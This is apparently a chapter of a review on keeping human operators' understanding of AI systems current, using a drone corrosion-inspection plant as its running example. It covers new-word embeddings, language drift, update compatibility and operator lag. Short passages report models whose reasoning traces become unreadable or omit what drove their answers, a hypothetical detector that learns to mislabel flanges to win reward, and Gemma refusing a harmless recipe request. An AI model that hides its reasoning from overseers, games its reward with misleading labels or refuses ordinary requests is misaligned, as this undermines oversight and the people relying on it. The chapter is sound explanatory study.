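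3. For each request, they supply a preferred answer that has the property they want and a rejected answer that lacks it.
4. They adjust the new token's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones, and leave every other number in the model alone.

Let *E* be the new word's embedding, *x* a request that contains the word, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ the preferred and rejected answers. Training adjusts *E* to minimise the average of a loss *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻), which falls as the model comes to favour *y*⁺. Since only *E* changes, the model responds exactly as before to any request that doesn't contain the word, which retraining the whole model wouldn't guarantee.

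They tested three words on Google's language model Gemma. The first was for keeping to a requested length. Without it, none of Gemma's answers to the test questions met the limits of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but many did with it.

The second word was for variety. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time, but Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that even 100 tries gave it only about a 20 per cent chance. The new word raised that chance substantially.

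The third word was meant to teach people what Gemma considers a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced answers that averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own scoring. The average was 3.2 for "extremely not" good answers, although the training had never included "not". When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. It often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word revealed part of its standard, but the difference in scores is modest.

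### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma 3. They trained a word for each of seven properties, using 2,100 examples per word, and tried it on 100 new questions. They also asked the model twelve questions about what each word meant, and a larger model condensed the replies into one instruction. The researchers then replaced the word with this instruction to see whether it had the same effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

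The table shows what percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each method closed. For instance, Gemma usually wrote about 43 sentences, while the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A score above 100 per cent means the answers went further than the examples.

| Property | New word | Instruction from the model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
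| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words gave strong control over everything except long answers. The descriptions also worked well, which is surprising because the training included no definitions. But a description can have the same effect on a score as a word without having the same meaning. The instruction for wrong answers included replying with a randomly chosen word or a string of characters, which produces wrong answers but isn't how most people would define them. The model's replies could also display the property they described, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the larger model sometimes picked up on the display.

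Some of the synonyms worked only on machines. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it gave "lack" as one of them. They then asked for "a lack answer" without using the new word, and the average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. If an ordinary word can affect a model in ways nobody would guess, the plant has to test its vocabulary on the machine even if every term looks clear to people.

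Operators would also need to combine words. The researchers trained three new words together, one each for answers that were short, answers that contained numbers, and answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability. When they asked for all three properties, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for putting examples in the request. When they asked only for short answers, the examples worked better, succeeding 92 per cent of the time against 74 per cent for the new word. A new word seems most worthwhile when the property is hard to convey by other means, as the third property was.

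### Chess concepts without names

People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from the values inside its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

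They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to be difficult. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, on the values inside the network. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are those values at the same point in the chosen and rejected lines, the weights had to satisfy

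*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, or the reverse if AlphaZero was avoiding something. Among the weights that met this condition, the program chose those with the smallest total size, which keeps the concept simple.

Most of the concepts were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on other positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of them. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than patterns in human games did.

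Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
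| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but they were tested on very few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles before and 12 after for each of the first three players, and 16 before and 16 after for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the group went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who saw other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have improved partly by learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. They did make this comparison with the computer student, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

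The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned at least some of the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop only to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. The player who had missed this called it "clever" after seeing the calculation. That player had solved none of four puzzles on the concept before, and later solved two of four new ones. Another player solved a puzzle on a different concept before the lesson and missed one after it.

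The researchers avoided the need for a new language by teaching through examples. The plant could likewise show inspectors a series of K marks, together with what later happened to each flange. But an inspector who has learned to recognise the marks still needs a name for them in the handover log.

### Making the system use people's words

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, would let a system use any internal form of reasoning but require it to explain itself and take advice in symbols that people already understand. Otherwise, they argue, people must either learn the machine's internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as highlighted patches of a picture. Raw data is too much work to interpret when a task involves many steps and explicit rules.

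To build such an interface, designers first collect words from users or from documents about the work. They then ground each word by connecting it to what the system senses. For "wet", users might supply pictures of wet and dry steel, which the system uses to train a classifier. If the operator asks why a drone didn't take the direct route, the system can sample many cases from its internal model, look for words that distinguish plans that work from plans that fail, and answer that a drone can't fly there while the crane is moving.

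People can use the same words to give advice. In a system from the same research group, a person training a program with feedback can name the objects that matter. A detector then finds them in the image, so she doesn't have to mark them by hand each time.

The vocabulary will usually be incomplete. If no combination of words explains a plan, the system can infer that one is missing and prompt the operator for it, perhaps by highlighting the part of a picture that it can't describe. A missing word is harder to detect when the system is interpreting a person. If the operator points to a paint blister and the system's vocabulary includes only "rust", it may wrongly label the blister "rust". Kambhampati and colleagues call the work of adding missing words and correcting mismatched ones vocabulary reconciliation. It extends Chakraborti and colleagues' model reconciliation for plans, which assumes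 that both sides already share a vocabulary.

An explanation in human words is an approximation. If the detector reacts to a pattern of glare that usually occurs on wet steel, "wet" will be right most of the time but misleading on a sunny day. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that explanations may be inexact and that people may have to learn new concepts from machines that surpass them, so the two approaches disagree less than they first seem to. For the drone console, it seems best to start with human words, record how often they fit, and coin a new one only when the failures have something in common. The case for human symbols rests mostly on argument and on a few systems from one research group, so it doesn't show how well operators would do with these symbols.

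### When people pick up the machine's words

Designers may not control which words people use. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had instructions to write either warmly or formally. Each person then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

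People reused an average of 3.00 words per utterance from their own chatbot's text, and 2.79 words from the text of someone who had used the other version. The second figure is a baseline, since anyone who discusses complaints will say "response" and "please". The difference was statistically significant but small, at about one extra word in every five utterances. What people wrote about their strategy afterwards did not differ significantly between the two versions.

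In a second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A recorded "AI" voice gave clues at set times. The clues were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice sounded either human or robotic. One team called the jewels "diamonds" the first seven times it mentioned them, then "gems" the next eight times, after the voice had used that word. Its members later suspected that the clues were misleading, and switched between the voice's word "duel" and their own word "sword" for another part of the puzzle.

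Across all teams, use of the AI's terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points after the AI spoke. It rose by 15 points when the AI had a human voice and gave helpful clues. Most participants did not see the AI as part of their team, and those who heard unhelpful clues trusted it less. Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams resisted an unhelpful AI's words for central ideas but absorbed its words for minor ones.

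Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Teams clearly resisted the central terms only when the unhelpful voice was also robotic. Use of minor terms rose by about 11 points with unhelpful clues but fell by 16 with helpful ones, and the experiment doesn't explain the fall. The study also reports an effect on shared mental models, but the test statistic and *p*-value for that effect don't match. It does give good evidence that distrust alone doesn't stop a team from using a machine's words.

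Whoever writes the console's messages partly sets the vocabulary of the handover log. If a language model writes them, its training may determine that vocabulary without anyone having chosen the words. A console that calls an unmarked flange "clear" could undo the work of teaching operators to write "no mark". The plant should settle its terms before the console goes into service, make the software use them, and listen to what people say at handover.

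### How a word's meaning drifts

A neologism is tied to the model it was made for. Further training changes the network, so the same embedding may have a different effect. A model's use of ordinary words can drift too, because training usually rewards results rather than normal usage.

Suppose one program at the plant writes a short note on each picture, and another reads the notes to decide where the drones fly. Engineers train both to find more faults per flight. At first, "wet" means the steel is wet, and the second program responds by ordering another picture. The first program then learns to write "wet" for any doubtful flange, including dry ones in shadow, because that gets it a second look. The drones find more faults, so training reinforces the habit. The two programs now work together better, but an operator who reads the notes thinks half the deck is wet.

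Researchers have seen language change in this way. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other in English. When both kept learning, their messages moved away from human language, so the researchers held one program fixed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had one program translate French into English and another translate that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the English drifted. The best remedy combined a reward for natural English with a requirement that the sentences match pictures. Rewarding natural English isn't enough by itself, because "wet steel" is natural English even when the flange it describes is dry.

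The same concern applies to the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, which developers read for signs of mistakes or misconduct. Models first learn to write from human text, but later training that rewards only correct answers does little to keep their reasoning readable. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of a model trained mainly in this way mixed languages and was hard to read. Rewarding a later model for keeping to one language helped but slightly reduced its performance. Other researchers have found models whose reasoning reads well but leaves out something that influenced the answer. These findings vary between models and can change with further training.

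Drift is especially hard to notice if people adopt the machine's usage. Operators who see "wet" beside every doubtful picture may start to use the word the same way, and inspectors may then use it in the corrections that retrain the detector. The staff and the software would then agree on when to use the word even if its meaning had drifted, so the plant should test both on reference pictures of steel that someone has checked by touch.

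## What learning and updates do to the operator's model

A new detector can be more accurate than the old one on reference pictures, yet the plant may miss more corrosion after installing it. Suppose engineers test both detectors on 1,000 pictures of flanges. The old one is right about 800, and its 200 errors are all on wet steel. The operator has learned that it fails there, so she checks wet flanges herself and never makes a mistake. The new detector is right about 850, but it is wrong about 60 dry flanges that the old one got right. If she still checks only the wet flanges, she won't catch those 60 errors.

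| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 800 dry pictures | 800 | 740 |
| Right on the 200 wet pictures | 0 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Mistakes the operator catches | 200 | 90 |
| Mistakes nobody catches | 0 | 60 |

The operator keeps checking wet steel and accepting every result on dry steel. She now misses 60 mistakes, up from none, and spends time on 110 wet pictures she no longer needs to check. If she had never checked anything, the update would have cut the mistakes that get through from 200 to 150. So the new detector is better for a plant that uses it unsupervised, but worse for one whose operator knows the old detector well. If she knew exactly where the new one fails, she could check only 150 pictures and again miss nothing.

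*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether a patient will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

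### The compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues extend the idea to a person's habits. Their compatibility score is

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right).

For the detector, *C* = 740/800, or 92.5 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means that the update introduced no new mistakes.

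Whether 92.5 per cent is high depends on how accurate the two models are. If the old detector is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850, both must be right on at least 650 of the same cases, so *C* can't be lower than about 81 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, *C* would be about 85 per cent, with 120 new mistakes. The new detector does better than chance at keeping the correct answers the operator relied on, but it still makes 60 new mistakes.

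The score counts every new mistake equally, whether or not the operator would catch it. If she also checked pictures taken in low sun, and all 60 new mistakes were among those, *C* would still be 92.5 per cent, but she would catch them all. Bansal and colleagues address this with a second definition, in which an update is locally compatible with a particular person if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right and she trusted it. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so they use the overall score instead.

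### What the training weight trades off

A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the classifier gives more probability to the right answer. The usual loss takes no account of the old model, so training treats a new mistake like any other. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual loss on a case. *D* equals *L* if the old model got the case right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses the weight *λ*. With *λ* = 0, training proceeds as usual. With *λ* = 3, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts four times as much as the same mistake on any other case.

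Suppose the plant could train either the detector in the table, which keeps 90 old mistakes and makes 60 new ones, or a second detector that corrects only 30 of the old mistakes but adds none, so it is wrong 170 times in 1,000. If each mistake adds 1 to the penalty, plus *λ* if it is new, the total is 150 + 60*λ* for the first detector and 170 for the second. Training would favour the first if *λ* is below one third and the second if it is above. (Real training works with probabilities, so this is only a rough guide.) With the higher *λ*, accuracy is two percentage points lower, but the operator is spared 60 new mistakes she wouldn't have caught.

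The right weight depends on who uses the detector. A new operator with no habits to protect gains little from compatibility, and with a very high weight, training does little to correct the old model's mistakes, which is where the new model could improve most. A developer could also train the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but Bansal and colleagues point out that this tends to reproduce the old model's mistakes as well as its successes.

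### Experiments with people and data sets

To test how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues reused the production-line game from their study of how people learn an AI's mistakes. Workers judged 150 objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, earning 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and losing 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which took time and earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average and could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

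After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the new version's mistakes followed the same rule as before. A second group got a compatible update, which might change the rule from "wrong on blue squares" to "wrong on small blue squares". The third group's version made mistakes on objects that the old version had judged correctly.

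Workers with the compatible update did better than they would have with no update. Those with the incompatible update did worse at first, even though their AI had become more accurate, but recovered as they learned the new rule. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly earns $3.20 on 100 objects. If all 15 of the new version's mistakes fell on objects she had learned to accept, she would earn $2.60 and lose $2.40, leaving 20 cents.

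Workers in the game learned after every object whether they had been right. An operator offshore may wait weeks to hear from an inspector, so she would probably take much longer to recover. Unlike the workers, though, she could ask someone what had changed.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using two methods for three kinds of prediction. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

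| Method | Prediction | Old model | New model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Small neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Small neural network | Failure to repay a loan | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
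| Small neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every new model ranked cases better than its predecessor, but also got wrong at least 24 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. The size of the improvement did not reliably predict compatibility. The two neural networks that improved most, by 0.13 and 0.14, got right only 76 and 53 per cent of the cases their predecessors had got right. But going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much larger step than adding a week of inspectors' corrections, so updates to the plant's detector should usually be more compatible than these.

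Retraining logistic regression with the extra penalty at first raised compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains in compatibility brought larger losses. A developer who has never tried the penalty can therefore probably gain some compatibility without losing much performance.

### Updates fitted to one person

An update can raise a program's average accuracy and still make the program less accurate for a particular user's work. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who mostly examines moles on faces. An update raises her program's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent overall but lowers it to 60 per cent on faces. She may notice and stop trusting the program altogether, or fail to notice and accept more wrong answers than before.

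They address this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of cases a particular user has met. They tried eight ways of combining the user's history with everyone else's data, and used data they had set aside to choose the best one for each user. To compare methods, they plotted accuracy against compatibility and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means the user gives up less accuracy for the same compatibility.

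The paper reports an average improvement of about 20 per cent, and more than 300 per cent for one user. Both figures come mainly from a test on ten students' records, in which the program had to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. The chosen method improved the area by 307 per cent for one student, but the next largest improvement was 47 per cent and the median was about 10 per cent. For three students, it did slightly worse than an ordinary compatible update. The paper gives the average as 22.7 per cent, but the plain average of the ten figures is about 42, so it presumably combines them in some other way.

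Personalisation tended to help students whose questions differed most from everyone else's. Martinez and colleagues shuffled each student's records before dividing them, because the method requires future cases to resemble past ones. This requirement is a serious limit for a system whose surroundings are changing. They also worked only from stored data, so no student used the updated program.

At the gas plant, personal detectors would create a new problem. If the night operator's version lets her keep her habits with dark pictures and the day operator's lets him keep his with glare, the same flange may be marked on one shift but not on the next. Each operator would have an accurate mental model of their own detector, but neither could rely on the other's log because the detectors would behave differently.

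### New versions of language models

People who build products on language models may face a new version every few months. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of its Gemini Flash model within three and a half months in 2026, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026). When a new version gets a case wrong that the old one got right, researchers call it a regression or "negative flip". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 − *C*. The drone detector's negative flip rate is 7.5 per cent.

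*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company whose search product relied on carefully written instructions to a model. With GPT-4-32k, the product passed every test in its suite. With the same instructions, it passed 98 per cent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. Because the product had passed every test with GPT-4-32k, these pass rates are also compatibility scores. They are high, but the engineers had written the tests to protect behaviour they already knew they needed.

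Users may also depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on individual requirements, such as whether an answer was easy to skim. Performance usually stayed stable or improved after an update, but it got worse in 22.9 per cent of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common when the instructions did not state the requirement. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely, on average, to write text that was easy to skim.

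Suppose a language model writes a note on each drone picture and, without being asked to, mentions wet steel first. The operator learns to read only the opening words. After an update, the notes are just as accurate but mention wet steel at the end. She would miss the warning, and a test of accuracy would not detect the problem.

The same update can also cause more regressions under some instructions than others. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, models judged whether documents answered a search query. When the researchers moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, regressions were 4.8 per cent with one set of instructions and 11.5 per cent with another. A maker's own compatibility figure would therefore be a poor guide to how an update will affect the plant's console, so the plant has to test the new version with the instructions it uses.

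### Can people tell whether an update helped?

All these figures compare one model with another. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how people judge an update. In the study, 280 online participants each trained a simple agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, the participant corrected the agent's moves, and the program replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched the corrections so far.

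Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. A control group was told only that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every update for them. In that group, the new agent was better in 74 per cent of cases on the board where the participant had corrected it, but in only 65 per cent across 18 different boards. A correction that improves the agent on one board can evidently make it worse on others.

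The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One group saw the agents on the board that the group had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. People who saw the board they had just corrected did so 42.0 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

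The people who saw the corrected board were still as satisfied with the demonstration as anyone, and felt they better understood how their corrections had changed the agent. An operator who watches a retrained detector correctly handle last week's disputed flange may be reassured in the same way. She would learn more from pictures on which the old and new detectors disagree.

A single striking contrast could also mislead, because the board with the largest difference may not be typical. To find that board, Solomon and colleagues needed a known score for every board, and the plant would similarly need pictures of flanges whose condition someone had confirmed.

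Earlier work suggests that what people say about an update doesn't reliably predict what they do. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed an AI's explanations but not its recommendations while people judged mushrooms or loans. People noticed the change, but it had no reliable effect on how often they took the advice. For loans, which they knew something about, their stated trust changed depending on how well the new explanations fitted what they already believed. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that ratings in negative reviews of a chatbot rose and fell from one version to the next, and that reviewers often compared the new version with an older one. The reviews show that some users notice and resent updates, but not whether anyone used the chatbot less well.

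None of these studies followed trained operators of a working system through an update. Any estimate of how long operators' old habits last, or how many mistakes those habits cause, is still an extrapolation from games.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) argues that people will relearn more slowly when they can't find out why a system changed. He uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't say why the current version answers differently from the previous one for the same input. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, a month apart, and get different diagnoses. She can't assume that the later one is right just because the program is newer. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea beyond the learned model to changes in the interface, the data a system receives, or the procedures for overseeing it.

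One objection is that human experts change their minds too. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that a program may affect far more decisions than a colleague does. He adds that copies of one program can come to behave differently if hospitals retrain them separately. An operator who moves between gas platforms could likewise find a detector with the same name and screen but different weaknesses.

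His claim about slower relearning is plausible, but he supports it with argument and Bansal and colleagues' experiments, which did not vary how much people knew about the reasons for an update. Telling the operator where the detector now fails may matter more than telling her why. If she knows it has started to miss rust on dry steel in shadow, she can check those pictures without understanding the cause.

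### How settled people become

Relearning also depends on whether the operator is still looking for a better way to work. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, inferred people's strategies from the information each person looked up during a series of decisions on a map. Most people used only two or three of the available facts. Over time they changed their strategies less and became easier to predict.

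The best performers tended to try different strategies before settling, while the weakest settled early. The correlation between changes in strategy and performance was 0.60 among the best and 0.18 among the weakest, though the lower figure could easily be chance. Capable people may simply find it easier to experiment, so this doesn't prove that experimenting made people better. The task also stayed the same, so we can't tell from this study who would have noticed a change. If the pattern holds for operators, those who settled early may be the last to find out that a detector has new weak points.

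In another experiment, Walsh and Feigh found that people tended to sort an AI's accuracy into a few broad classes instead of judging it on a continuous scale. A detector could therefore get steadily worse for some time while the operator still thought of it as "good".

People who understand their AI partner well may recover better from other misunderstandings. In a preliminary experiment, participants who began with an incomplete understanding of the task scored about 13 per cent lower than those who understood both the task and the AI. If their understanding of the AI was incomplete too, they scored about 22 per cent lower. Over time, those who understood the AI largely made up for what they didn't know about the task. But the AI did not change during the experiment, and an update would undermine the knowledge that helped them.

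### When the system changes a little at a time

A gradual change may never surprise the operator enough to make her rethink her model. Suppose the drones' batteries are ageing, and the software learns to raise the charge at which a drone must fly home by one percentage point a week. The operator starts with the old value in mind. Each week she sees a drone turn back earlier than she expected, and she corrects a fifth of the gap between her belief and the real threshold.

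Let *d* be the weekly change, *a* the fraction she corrects, and *g* the gap just before she corrects it. A week later the gap is

(1 − *a*)*g* + *d*.

The gap stops growing when this equals *g*, at *g* = *d*/*a*. With *d* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, it settles at 5 points.

| Week | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 4.9 |

By then she learns one point a week, but the threshold rises just as fast, so she never catches up. If the threshold stopped rising, the gap would shrink by a fifth each week and fall below one point after eight weeks.

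The lag gets worse when the operator sees the threshold in action less often. If she can correct her belief only every second week, the threshold moves two points between corrections, and the gap approaches 10 points instead of 5.

Rare observation can also reduce the fraction she corrects, because a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose the detector's accuracy on dry steel falls from 95 to 90 per cent, and each week an inspector tells her the correct answers for ten pictures of dry steel. There is a 35 per cent chance that the detector will get all ten right. It would be sensible for her to change her estimate only slightly after one week, but her estimate would then lag behind the change in the detector.

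The lag is worst where she has stopped checking. If she accepts every result on dry steel and nobody reports back, *a* is zero there, and the gap grows for as long as the detector drifts. Her careful checks of wet steel keep her up to date only about wet steel. They might even mislead her about the rest, since people can carry expectations from one task to a substantially different one (*The Belief Update Gate*, 2026).

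Real people don't correct a fixed fraction of every gap. The operator might ignore a small difference for months, then relearn the threshold in a day after a drone turns back at an awkward moment. Her lag would then rise and fall sharply, and its average would depend on what gets her attention.

### When both sides learn at once

An operator adapts to a system by changing what she asks for, and the system may be learning from her requests at the same time. Suppose a steady crosswind shifts the drones' pictures one metre to the left of the flange, and the operator and the software both learn to aim further right. If each corrects half the error, the next picture is centred, but if each corrects all of it, the pictures alternate between one metre too far right and one metre too far left.

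If the operator corrects a fraction *a* of the error and the software corrects a fraction *b* at the same time, the error after each picture is (1 − *a* − *b*) times what it was before. It shrinks as long as *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2. If they take turns, each responding to the other's latest correction, the error becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) times what it was.

| Operator corrects | Software corrects | Error after one picture, both at once | Error after each has taken a turn |
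|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.40 m left | 0.45 m left |
| 50% | 50% | None | 0.25 m left |
| 80% | 80% | 0.60 m right | 0.04 m left |
| 100% | 100% | 1 m right | None |

Two fast learners that act at the same time therefore keep reacting to each other's changes, though either would do well alone. Taking turns prevents this, as does making one side learn much more slowly. This conclusion rests only on arithmetic and assumes that both sides see the error immediately. Delay would make the problem more likely, because each side would be correcting an error that the other had already corrected.

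Even when the error disappears, the operator and the software may have split the correction arbitrarily. If a drone operator aims half a metre to the right and the software corrects the remaining half metre, the pictures are fine until her shift ends. Her relief then aims straight at the flange, and his pictures are half a metre off. He will probably think the drone is faulty, and she may not be able to explain the error, because she may never have noticed that she was compensating.

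Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, calls this mutual learning co-adaptation and describes it as the process that builds shared mental models between people and AI. His review presents no original data, and the crosswind example suggests that two sides can work well together even if neither has an accurate model of the other.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates mutual learning between a planner and an AI that assess whether a military strike would cause disproportionate harm to civilians. For the first 30 simulated minutes, both became more competent and the planner gave the AI more authority. Then trust collapsed faster than the process for overseeing the AI could respond, and the planner abruptly withdrew that authority. The simulation illustrates how this can happen, but the result depends on numbers the researchers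 chose, and no people took part. As printed, the equation for trust also seems to subtract the quality of the AI's explanations. If so, good explanations would lower trust and could have helped cause the collapse.

Evidence from real human-robot pairs is mixed. Nikolaidis and Shah's cross-trained pairs did well, but they swapped roles during practice, which is closer to taking turns than to both partners learning at the same time. Maathuis and Cools cite a rescue task in which structured lessons helped people understand their robot partner without necessarily improving the team's performance.

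Brain-computer interfaces offer a reason to keep the machine constant for a while. These interfaces use a program called a decoder to turn brain activity into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. In 2009, Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena reported that when they kept the decoder constant, monkeys became skilled at controlling a cursor, and their brain activity settled into a stable pattern that they could recall from day to day. Small changes to the decoder disrupted this control, but the monkeys could later learn a second decoder without losing their skill with the first. An operator's knowledge of a detector is very different from a monkey's motor skill, but she too may need a period in which the machine stays the same, or she will always be learning an outdated version.

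## Keeping shared understanding current

An operator has time to learn a machine that stays the same for a while. Somebody still has to decide when the machine may change, and then make sure the operator catches up. This takes five steps: detecting that the system's behaviour or a word's meaning has changed, judging whether the change matters to the operator's decisions, telling her about it, letting her practise, and confirming that she now predicts the system correctly.

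### Detecting a change

A version number shows that the detector has been replaced, but not how the new one differs. Engineers can find the differences by running both versions on the same pictures and collecting those on which they disagree. They don't need to know the right answers to do this, so they can use every picture the drones took last month. In the earlier example, where the old detector classified 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the new one 850, the two would disagree on 170. If "corroded" and "sound" are the only possible answers, an inspector who checks those 170 will find all 60 new mistakes and all 110 corrections.

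The comparison misses the 90 pictures that both versions get wrong. It also misses changes outside the software. If the plant repaints its pipes, both versions may fail in the same way, and inspectors will notice only if they regularly check a sample of new pictures.

The plant should compare each new version of the detector with the one the operator last practised on, because small weekly changes can add up. Suppose the plant investigates whenever two versions disagree on more than 5 pictures in 100, and each week's detector differs from the previous week's on 2 in 100, always on a new kind of picture. Comparing consecutive versions would never trigger an investigation, but after ten weeks the detector would differ on 20 in 100 from the one the operator learned.

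Operators can help by logging every surprise, such as a drone that turns back early. Keeping the log takes little effort and can reveal changes that no engineer thought to test for. But it can't reveal a change that looks normal, such as a detector that stops marking rust. To check that the operator, the inspector and the software still use words the same way, the plant can give them the same pictures and compare their terms with the results of a hands-on inspection of the steel.

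Manuals go out of date too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running language models that write software, mentions a reference document that carries a fingerprint of its source, a short code calculated from the source's contents. If anyone edits the source, its code no longer matches the one in the document. The drone manual could carry a fingerprint of the flight software. If the codes didn't match, the plant would know that the manual might be wrong, but not which sentence to correct.

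### Judging whether it matters

An engineer can judge a change by checking how the operator's current habits would work with the new version. In the detector example, this check shows that she would miss the 60 new mistakes on dry steel, so the plant has to deal with those before release. It can deal with the wet pictures that she would now check needlessly after release.

Rare but serious cases are harder to judge. Suppose the engineers test the new version on 300 pictures of cracked flanges and it finds every crack. A detector that misses one crack in 100 would still pass that test about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. So the plant can be fairly confident only that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. Whether that is good enough depends on how many cracks the plant has and what would happen if one were missed.

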